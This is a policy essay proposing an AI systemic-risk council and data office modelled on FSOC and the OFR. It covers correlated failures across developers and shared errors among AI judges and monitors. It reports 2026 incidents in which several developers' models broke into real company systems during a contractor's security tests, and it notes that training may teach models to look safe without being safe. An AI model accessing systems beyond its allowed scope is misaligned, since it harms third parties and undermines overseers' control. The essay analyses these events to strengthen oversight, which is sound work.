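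At the end of September, Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, were already raising questions about how anyone would enforce the accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. On October 4 the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has some experience of a council of regulators, because he sat on FSOC while leading the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

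The task force took its first action within days, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It had adopted a charter by October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the six companies. By December 31 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026)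 also quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

Every item on that list concerns only the company carrying it out. The task force brings the six companies together and could in principle compare their auditors' findings, but none of the published commitments requires this. If several companies hired the same auditor, that firm might learn more about their shared weaknesses than the government does.

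*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three firmer proposals in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. SAFE, which is still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits come close to controlling the build-up of risk over time, but they would apply to companies individually. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

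### Testing each model and looking across them

In finance, FINRA and FSOC are parts of the same structure. FINRA examines brokers, the SEC supervises FINRA, and the SEC chair sits on FSOC. The FINRA-style plans for AI would create the lower part of this structure but not the council.

For some risks, a body that tests every frontier model already sees the whole system. If its examiners found a jailbreak in one company's model, they could try the same technique on the other companies' models within days, and they would do it better than a committee of agency heads. Thomas's design also includes a standing committee of safety officers from all the developers, who would warn the board about emerging risks.

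Such a body seems less likely to control the total risk from all developers, because someone would have to divide a tolerable level of risk among them and shrink every share when another company arrived. The industry governors on the board would be voting on their own companies' shares of the risk and on how much room to leave for a newcomer. Independent governors would outnumber them, but the job of certifying models doesn't require anyone to ask what the total is.

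Requiring every developer to pass the same tests creates another difficulty. Developers will train and adjust their models until they pass, and whatever the tests don't measure may go wrong in all of the models at once. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. The body that wrote the tests is also badly placed to judge how dangerous their gaps are.

Some of the risk also lies outside the membership. A hospital group or a power company may rely on two models from different developers without knowing that both run in the same data center. The tester would have authority over the developers, but other agencies oversee hospitals and power companies.

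A single organization could still perform both functions. The Bank of England does so for finance, with one committee for the system and a separate authority for individual firms. The two functions need different decision-makers and must answer different questions, but they can share data and technical staff. Sharing staff would be sensible for AI because few people can test frontier models. Sharing also creates a security risk, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

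### Are councils too cumbersome?

Thomas considers a council but dismisses it in one sentence because multiagency committees such as FSOC "have proved cumbersome". FSOC's minutes give this objection some support. FSOC rarely uses its formal power to recommend standards. It issued guidance on designation in 2012, rewrote it in 2019 and 2023, and in December 2025 was discussing a return to much of the 2019 version. The December meeting came three months after the previous one, and developers can release several AI models in that time.

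But Thomas was choosing a supervisor for the self-regulatory body. That supervisor would approve rules, review budgets, hear appeals and punish violations, often on a deadline. Ten agency heads would do this badly, so one agency should have the job. A council that watches the whole system has less to decide, and it need not vote before every release. It must make sure someone collects comparable information, look for what the developers have in common, and press the responsible agency when it finds a problem.

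Agencies would have to coordinate even without a council. The June executive order already relied on several agencies to measure a single kind of capability, and other institutions have the knowledge required to judge biological or nuclear risks. A regulator in the Commerce Department would have to consult all of them, and would have less standing than a council to insist on an answer.

An AI council could be designed to act faster than FSOC. A regulator has 90 days to answer a section 120 recommendation, three times the longest review period in Google's plan, so a model could be tested and released long before the reply was due. An AI council would need answers within perhaps two weeks, a full-time staff with authority to request information between meetings, and a rule letting any two members call an urgent session.

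Political control is a harder problem than slowness. Thomas observes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will follow the party in power. A council of these agency heads would have the same weakness. In 2025, FSOC shifted the focus of its annual report toward economic growth, as its chair wanted, and its members voted for the report unanimously. An AI council under a similar chair might spend its time looking for obstacles to AI adoption. Requiring the council to publish its estimate of the total risk every quarter would help a little, because it would have to commit to something in writing. The self-regulatory board has an advantage here because the president could not remove its members.

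### A council for AI in the United States

The following sketch borrows FSOC's form and tries to avoid its slowness. It would have nine votes:

- a full-time chair, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms
- the head of the new frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, or until it exists the head of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation
- the directors of the NSA and CISA, for cyberattacks
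- the secretaries of energy and of health, for nuclear and biological risks
- the Treasury secretary, who would connect the council to FSOC
- the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for harm to consumers
- an independent technical expert, on the pattern of FSOC's insurance member

The Commerce secretary, though the obvious choice for chair, would have a conflict of interest, because under SAFE the secretary could block a model's release, and the council should be free to say that the Commerce Department has been too lenient. The head of any FINRA-style testing body, the director of an office that collects developers' data, and state officials would attend without a vote. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public interest groups on the standards body, and observers from both would make sense on the council too, at least for the unclassified part of a meeting.

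Congress should let the council require developers to supply information in a common format, covering internal models as well as released ones, and to take part in joint exercises. The council should also be able to require any federal agency that receives a formal recommendation to act on it or publish its reasons for refusing, with a classified annex where necessary.

The council could only recommend measures that directly affect a company, such as a stricter safety standard, a delay before release, or a lower risk allowance for every developer. The frontier regulator would make the decisions, and the courts could review them. In an emergency, the council might recommend that the Commerce secretary halt a model, and the secretary would have to answer within a day. The council could also ask Congress to fill gaps in the law, and ask companies to act voluntarily before the law requires it.

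Because of these limits, the council would depend on a regulator with authority over developers. Without one, the agencies receiving the council's recommendations could do little more than pass them on to the developers. Congress could create both in the same act, but if it has to choose, the regulator should come first. The council could start earlier as an advisory body, perhaps with the existing task force required to compare the six companies' audits.

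The states would bring their own experience, and none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, in December 2025, her office announced that the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, would house an office to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department mostly supervises banks and insurers one at a time, so placing the office there does not make it macroprudential, but its annual report could be macroprudential if it compared the developers with one another.

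## A data office that adds up firms' reports

A council can compare companies only if it can put their reports side by side. American regulators could not do this when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR) is meant to fix that.

### The exposures to Lehman

Lehman had as many as 8,000 subsidiaries, according to Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017), and Morgan Stanley had about 3,500. A Lehman subsidiary and a Morgan Stanley subsidiary could therefore owe each other money in up to about 28 million different pairings. Years of mergers had also left the big financial firms with many separate computer systems, which recorded the same trading partner under different names and codes.

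Suppose a bank's loan desk expects $40 million from "Lehman International", its derivatives desk expects $25 million from "LBI Europe", and a third desk owes $30 million to "Lehman Bros. London". If all three names belong to one company, the bank can probably subtract what it owes from what it is owed, leaving $35 million at risk. If they belong to three companies, it may lose $65 million and still have to pay the $30 million. Someone has to look up each name to find out which is true, and there isn't time to do that for thousands of names in the week of a bankruptcy.

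Regulators knew even less than the banks. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) point out that before 2010 neither Lehman nor AIG had to tell any regulator how much it had borrowed or how exposed it was to other firms.

### Codes, rules and subpoenas

One remedy was the legal entity identifier (LEI), a permanent 20-character code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. The Office of Financial Research led the effort to create it. Each code comes with a record identifying the company and its owners. With these codes, the bank in the example could have grouped every desk's records by company and parent company and calculated its total in minutes.

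Such a code is of little use until most firms have one. In 2017 it cost $75, but adapting a bank's computer systems cost far more, so every bank had a reason to wait for the others. Some asked regulators to make registration compulsory. American and European derivatives regulators did require the codes, and the number issued rose from about 683,000 in October 2017 to almost 3.1 million by 2025, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. But gaps remain, and for the Office's *Sizing the U.S. Cross-Border Repo Market* (2026), analysts had to work out some companies' home countries by hand from their legal names.

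The office's powers are narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*, it can make rules only about collecting data and standardizing its format. FSOC's member agencies must apply the office's formats to the firms they regulate, and if an agency hasn't done so within three years, the office can apply them itself. The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* also lets the office demand reports from any financial company, but the office must first consult the company's regulator and use existing information whenever possible.

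The director can subpoena data after finding in writing that the office needs it and has coordinated with the company's regulator. A federal court can enforce the subpoena and punish disobedience as contempt. These powers apply to financial companies, so the OFR could not simply use them on AI developers.

### Five trillion dollars of unseen lending

The Office of Financial Research's (OFR) largest recent data project concerns repurchase agreements, or repos. A borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back later at a set price, so the deal is in effect a short-term loan with the security as collateral. Hedge funds borrow heavily this way. The OFR's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024) recounts that when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed in 1998, it had repo deals with 75 firms, many of which reportedly did not know its total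 exposure.

Regulators eventually obtained detailed data on three of the repo market's four segments. The fourth consists of deals that two firms make directly, without a clearinghouse or custodian bank. FSOC first called for a permanent collection of repo data in 2016. When repo rates spiked in September 2019 and rose again in March 2020, regulators could not see a substantial part of the trading. The OFR proposed a rule on the fourth segment in January 2023, adopted it in May 2024 and had the full data in July 2025, nine years after FSOC's request.

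The rule covers firms with at least $10 billion of such commitments. Each firm sends in one file a day with the same 32 items for every outstanding deal, including the lender, borrower, amount, rate and dates. The OFR expected to see more than 90 percent of the volume with only about 40 brokers and dealers reporting at first.

The Office of Financial Research's *The OFR's New Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo* (2024) put this segment of the repo market at $2 trillion at the end of 2022. The office's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) used the new reports and put it at $5.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the difference may be growth, and more than a quarter of the deals were in foreign currencies, which earlier collections had mostly missed. The estimate for the whole market rose by only $700 billion, to $12.6 trillion.

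The data also show who is lending to whom. *Affiliate repo accounts for sixth of US market* reports that about $2.1 trillion of the market was lending between companies with the same parent. Counting those loans as links between separate banks would have overstated the danger of contagion.

### Cuts to the office

The OFR spent $100.5 million in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, and its staff averaged 189 full-time positions. For fiscal 2026, it estimated spending of $85.5 million and 72 positions. About $23.5 million of that spending was for one-time costs of shrinking the office, such as severance pay, which left an ordinary budget of roughly $62 million.

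The office's headcount fell steeply during 2025, which the year's average does not show. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports 205 staff in January 2025 and 109 by the end of September. In March 2026 the remaining staff received notice of layoffs that were to leave about 70 people. One of those who had stayed told Government Executive that the administration did not want an early warning system (*A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*, 2026). The office has also shut down a computing platform, launched in 2023, on which FSOC's member agencies could analyze data together.

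Republicans in Congress have tried several times to go further. Brookings notes that Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills against the office's funding in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have limited the fees supporting FSOC and the OFR to about $16 million a year. The two together expected to spend $136 million. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision broke the rules for budget bills, and the Senate dropped it.

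Supporters of these measures say the OFR duplicates the work of other agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, finds some truth in this for the research and the annual report, since the Federal Reserve and academics produce similar work. But if the OFR closed, another agency would have to take over collecting data on direct repo deals, assuming one had the authority. The OFR still uses its repo data. In August 2026 it published *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026*, which compares how much different kinds of firms use clearinghouses.

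Congress had tried to shield the OFR from politics by paying for it with fees on large banks instead of annual appropriations. This did not help much, because the director sets the budget in consultation with the Treasury secretary, and the OFR has had no permanent director since 2022. An AI data office with the same design would be just as easy to shrink. Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill in January 2026 to set a minimum budget and staff for FSOC and the OFR. An AI office should have both minimums from the start.

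### A template for AI developers

An AI data office would deal with fewer companies than the OFR does, perhaps ten at first. Each would fill in the same six fields.

| Field | What the developer enters | Question about the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Models and derivatives | A permanent code for each version, its parent's code, and how the developer made one from the other | If one model has a flaw, which others may have inherited it? |
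| Suppliers and cloud providers | Each important supplier's LEI, the service, the site and its share of the developer's needs | How many developers would a single supplier's failure hit? |
| Training compute | Calculations so far in every large training run, updated monthly | How fast are the developers together scaling up? |
| Internal use | Hours worked by unreleased models, what the models can access, and the share of the work under monitoring | How much advanced AI is running before any outsider has checked it? |
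| Evaluation results | Success rates on shared tests under fixed conditions | How many developers have passed the same danger point, and how close are the others? |
| Incidents | Date, severity, model code, suspected cause and later corrections | Are failures becoming more common, and do they have a common cause? |

A model's name is a poor identifier because a developer can change a model without renaming it, and another company can rename a copy. The office could tie each model's code to a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's file. But changing one number in the file changes the whole hash, so hashes can't show that two models are related. The developer must therefore report the parent model and state whether it trained the parent further, compressed it, or used its outputs to train a new model. Thousands of people modify models that are free to download,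 and few of them would file a report, but the websites that host those models could register the new versions.

Suppliers are ordinary companies, so the office could identify them with the company codes finance already uses. It should ask about data vendors, outside testers and security software as well as cloud computing. The Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) warns that trouble at an outside provider can spread to all its customers, and AI developers buy from a fairly small group of providers too. A supplier's physical site also matters because two cloud companies may rent space in the same building.

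Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers should report it during training, because a figure reported once the model is finished comes too late to act on. The total across developers would indicate how quickly risk may be building up, much as total lending does in a credit boom. This measure is rough because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

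A yes-or-no answer about whether a developer uses its models internally would reveal very little. One developer might let an unreleased model answer staff questions, while another lets ten thousand copies rewrite the code that trains the model's successor. To distinguish these cases, the office would need to know how many hours the models run, what permissions they have and what share of their use is monitored. If total hours doubled in a quarter and the monitored share fell at most developers, the council would have a reason to act before any company had broken its own safety framework.

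The evaluation field is the hardest to standardize because results depend on how the tests are run. Suppose one developer reports that its model succeeds at 40 percent of hacking tasks and another reports 60 percent. If the first model had one attempt at each task and the second had ten, and if attempts were independent, the second model's success rate on a single attempt would be only about 9 percent. The office would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the spending limit and whether the safeguards are on, and replace the tests as they become too easy for newer models.

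Firms should report incidents within days, even if the cause is still unknown. Each event needs its own number so that the office doesn't count it twice when both the developer and a customer report it. Firms should also report near misses, because serious failures may be too rare to show a trend.

Two laws already give governments some of this information. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, report serious incidents, and keep documentation of its training compute and evaluations that the Commission can request. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.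 These reports partly fill the compute and incident fields, although the two laws define incidents differently. The summaries need not state the extent of internal use, and developers report evaluation results in their own units. Neither law creates a common code that links a model to its derivatives at other companies, or requires routine reports on suppliers in a form that officials could match across developers.

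### Adding up secret numbers

These reports would contain some of the developers' most valuable secrets, and a list of weaknesses that several models share would help attackers. The OFR is not allowed to publish confidential data, and agencies that receive its data must protect them at least as well as it does. Kutler writes that the OFR has never had a data breach, although critics have accused it of putting firms at risk of one. An AI office would need similar rules and probably stronger security.

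Published totals can also reveal a firm's confidential figures. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one company accounts for most of it, and an AI office overseeing only ten or so developers would have to do this frequently.

Abbe and colleagues designed a way for banks to compute a total without revealing their individual figures to anyone, even a regulator. Suppose developers A, B and C have had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. They agree to do all arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 99, wrapping around like a clock, so that 113 becomes 13 and −30 becomes 70. The result is correct as long as the true total is below 100.

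Each developer sends every other developer a private random number between 0 and 99. It then adds the numbers it received to its own count, subtracts those it sent, and publishes the result.

| Developer | Secret count | Received | Sent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 35 from B, 72 from C | 61 to B, 18 to C | 32 |
| B | 7 | 61 from A, 27 from C | 35 to A, 90 to C | 70 |
| C | 2 | 18 from A, 90 from B | 72 to A, 27 to B | 11 |

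The published results add up to 113, which is 13 on the circle and equals 4 + 7 + 2. The random numbers cancel because each was added once and subtracted once.

Developer A might try to work out B's count. It knows the two random numbers it exchanged with B, and removing them from B's published 70 leaves 44. This is B's count plus 27 minus 90, but A hasn't seen the 27 or the 90. With other random numbers, a count of 0 or 30 would have produced the same 44, and every possibility is equally likely. A can learn only that B and C had 9 incidents between them, which it could find anyway by subtracting its own 4 from the total.

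Abbe and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of participants, and they illustrate it with the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The method needs two rounds of messages and is fast even with thousands of participants. The proof assumes that everyone follows the instructions and nobody colludes. If A and C share their numbers with each other, they can subtract their 4 and 2 from the total and learn that B had 7.

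The method also cannot detect a false report. If B enters 0 instead of 7, the total comes out as 6, with no sign of an error. C could wait until the others have published, calculate that they had 11 incidents between them, and then decide what to claim. Requiring all firms to lock in their results before any are revealed would prevent C from doing this, but B could still enter a false number.

Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need inspections and penalties, but argue that firms would have little reason to lie, since nobody could see their figures. That seems too hopeful for AI developers. If a high total leads to stricter rules for everyone, the company with 7 of the 13 incidents has the most to gain from reporting none, and the method hides which company it was.

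A total of 13 also does not show whether the incidents had the same cause. A related method from the same paper can help determine this. It multiplies two private lists item by item and reveals only the sum of the products. Two developers could each try the same 1,000 attacks on their own models and mark each success with a 1 and each failure with a 0. The method would then give the number of attacks that worked on both models. If 40 attacks worked on one model and 50 on the other, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 2, so an overlap of 30 would point to a shared weakness. But a dishonest developer could enter a 1 for a single attack and a 0 for every other attack to find out whether that attack works on its rival's model.

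For most of the template, a legal duty to report to one well-protected office works better, because the office must know which companies to warn. Secret addition is more useful where developers would never accept a common office, for example between the United States and China. Abbe and colleagues expected it to remove a political obstacle to cooperation between regulators in different countries. But neither government could easily inspect the other's developers, so each would have to decide how far to trust a total it could not check.

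## Correlated exposures among AI developers

Once a data office has the developers' reports, its analysts can look for anything that several developers depend on. Bank supervisors have worked on this problem for longer and have three main ways of measuring it.

### How finance measures shared exposure

The simplest measure compares what two firms own. If one bank keeps 60 percent of its assets in mortgage securities and another keeps 40 percent, their overlap in mortgage securities is 40 percent. An analyst takes the smaller share for every type of asset and adds them up. The total runs from 0, for banks with nothing in common, to 100 percent, for identical portfolios. Greenwood and colleagues' fire-sale model uses balance-sheet data of this kind.

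Another approach maps the debts between banks to trace contagion, whereas comparing assets helps to find common shocks. Suppose bank A owes bank B 10, and B has equity of 5. If A fails and repays 40 percent of its debts, B loses 6 and fails too. The analyst then repeats the calculation for B's lenders, and continues until no more banks fail.

The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a third measure, CoVaR, in 2008. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm exceeds only with some small probability, such as in one week out of 100. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system in weeks when one particular bank is in distress, meaning that its loss equals its own VaR:

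P(system's loss > CoVaR | bank's loss = bank's VaR) = 1%

Suppose the financial system's one-in-100 loss is 12 percent when a bank is in distress and 7 percent in an ordinary week for that bank. The difference of 5 percentage points, known as ΔCoVaR, is the bank's estimated contribution to systemic risk. A high figure may mean that the bank causes losses at other banks, or only that they all own the same assets.

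Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate these losses from share prices. They need a long record of prices because a one-in-100 week occurs only about once every two years. Analysts can compare holdings and map debts using balance sheets and contracts instead of share prices. To estimate the cost of a fire sale, however, they also need to estimate how far asset prices would drop.

CoVaR does not transfer well to AI because, as Mehta points out, no market continuously reprices the risk that a developer poses. Google's and Meta's share prices mostly reflect expected profits and might barely move after a failure that hurts other people. A conditional measure is still useful. An analyst could give two models the same tests and measure how much more often the second model fails on the items that the first one failed.

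### What developers have in common

AI developers could be exposed to the same shock through at least seven channels.

- **Training data.** Developers collect much of their text from the same public internet, so errors or deliberately planted material can reach many models.
- **Data vendors.** Outside companies supply examples and human ratings for training. One vendor's careless work could affect several customers, and a break-in could expose all their plans.
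- **Cloud and chip suppliers.** An outage at one cloud company, or a security flaw in a widely used chip, can disrupt developers that have no dealings with each other.
- **Open-source tools.** Many companies use the same free software to train and run models. An attacker who slips malicious code into an update could get into all of them.
- **Evaluation suites.** Developers who use the same tests, or hire the same testing firm, will tend to miss the same dangers.
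- **Safety techniques.** If a popular training method teaches models to look safe without making them safe, it will do so wherever developers use it.
- **Other models' outputs.** A developer who trains a model on the answers of an older one may copy its flaws along with its skills.

Mehta also identifies employees who move between companies and take their habits with them as a source of correlated exposure. Under Mehta's proposal, a central coordinator would raise an alarm when the same type of jailbreak works at two or more developers within a set period, or when several developers cross a danger threshold at about the same time. Mehta concedes that the measurements this requires do not exist yet, and that banking needed decades of reporting before regulators could measure the links between banks.

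Suppliers are the easiest part, because a developer has contracts and invoices for them. The table below uses invented figures for the five developers in the earlier example.

| Developer | Computing from cloud P | Computing from cloud Q | Computing from its own data centers | Outside security tests by firm T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
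| D | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Overlap in computing is calculated the same way as overlap in assets. A and B share 50 percent through cloud P and nothing through cloud Q, so their overlap is 50 percent. C and D share 60 percent through cloud Q. Each company's own data centers count as separate suppliers, so E has no overlap with anyone.

Without the last column, E would look like the most independent of the five developers. Four of the developers rely on testing firm T, including B and C, which have no cloud company in common. Each column also shows how many developers one supplier's failure would affect, so a table like this can be used to design scenarios for stress tests.

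A supplier's share of a developer's spending or computing can be a poor guide to the damage that supplier could cause. A testing firm may account for a tiny part of a developer's budget and still have access to the developer's most dangerous model. The table also omits methods that developers learned from the same research papers, because learning them this way leaves no payment record. Supervisors have to infer these shared methods from how the models behave.

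### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a public collection of answers from 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. In another public collection, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

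Buying from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in the 71-model collection, where two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more in that collection. In the paper's regression, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In the larger collection, the increases were about 5 points for accuracy, 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared base architecture.

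Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An office with a record of each model's parent models could check whether there was one.

Random guessing is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met might also fall for the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a related problem, which is that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Their measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce at those levels of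 accuracy, and divides by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and did not establish a cause.

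Shared mistakes matter for safety because developers often use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and each grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71 percent and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

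Adding more checkers does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

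9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is weaker evidence that the models are alike than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three forecasters always said 50 percent, their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they had nothing else in common.

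Other evidence suggests that better models do not fail more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs written by different models, using a score on which 0 means independent failures. The most correlated pair, two weaker models, scored 2.40, while GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80. These results may differ from those on multiple-choice questions because a program can go wrong in many more ways. It is therefore unsettled whether models fail more alike as they improve, though even the pair that scored 0.80 failed together more often than expected by chance.

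### How much diversity is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects error rates to shared errors. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 open-weight models, using simple detectors that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of detector it rose slightly. That share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so choosing two accurate detectors helped more than choosing models from different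 families.

That advice may not carry over to rare failures. If two checkers each err 20 percent of the time, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both err from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, a drop of about a sixth. If each errs 2 percent of the time, the same change lowers it from 0.75 to 0.55 percent, a drop of about a quarter. Checkers that rarely fail would almost never fail together if they were independent, so nearly all of their shared failures come from the correlation. If serious accidents at AI developers are rare, they are closer to the second case.

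An overseer who wants diverse checkers also needs a way to recognize them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that uses only the models' published answers. They compress two models' answers to the same question together, much as a zip program does, and measure how much space this saves over compressing them separately. They then correct for length and for how often each character appears. Pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common gave fewer identical wrong answers on ten families of benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. Still, a data office could run this test on 38 models, as Tieman and Markou did, without asking any developer for confidential information.

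All of these studies measure mistakes on test questions, and serious accidents may have different causes. Two models that fail the same logic puzzle may respond differently to a jailbreak. The attack-by-attack comparison described earlier, in which developers try the same 1,000 attacks on their own models, would be a more direct test.

### Why careful companies choose the same tools

Developers could avoid some of these overlaps by building their own tests and methods, but they have good reasons not to. Suppose each developer's own test catches 80 percent of dangerous flaws and a commercial test catches 90 percent. A developer considering only its own models would buy the commercial test. If two developers use their own tests, and the tests miss flaws independently, both will miss a flaw that their models share 4 percent of the time. If both buy the commercial test, they miss the same 10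 percent. Each developer then misses half as many flaws, but a shared flaw is 2.5 times as likely to get past both.

This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a stronger result in a model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

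When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the candidate ranked second, and no one independently checks whether that ranking is wrong. With separate rankings, the second firm judges the candidates independently and may spot someone the first firm overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can hurt both firms even without an unusual shock. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither had switched.

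It is unclear how far this applies to AI safety, because developers looking for flaws do not compete for a limited supply of them. But the incentive does carry over. A company that picks the best available tool has no reason to consider the downside of making the same choice as everyone else, just as a bank has no reason to consider how its borrowing would affect a future fire sale.

The size of the harm is also in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But particular people can be badly harmed even when the average loss is small. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview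 anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75^20) if the firms had judged independently.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In May 2026, AI models from four developers broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta announced this separately in late July and early August. Google did so in September, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. At first, these looked like separate failures.

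One testing firm, Irregular, ran all the tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that the four disclosures concerned the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. The test machines had live internet access, although the models' instructions described a simulation. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that there was a "misunderstanding" between it and Irregular.

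This is a very clear example of a common shock, because Google's model would have reached the outside systems even if Anthropic's had not, and this did not require any dealings between the developers. It corresponds to the column for testing firm T in the invented table above.

Constantin concludes that the episode was largely a problem of supplier management, since the models were doing what they were told to do in the exercise. That seems right about the missing barrier, but how much the models contributed is still unclear. If Irregular tested ten models on the faulty setup and only these four got into real systems, the other six may have learned something in training that the four had not. If all ten got in, the setup or a tendency common to all the models is a better explanation. Martin asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, and the company would not say.

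Researchers could test whether the misleading instructions or the models' training caused this behavior by running many developers' models in a sealed copy of the same environment and changing one thing at a time. A good first change would be to tell the models that the targets are real. If the models then stopped, that would suggest the instructions were the cause, and if they carried on, that would suggest their training was.

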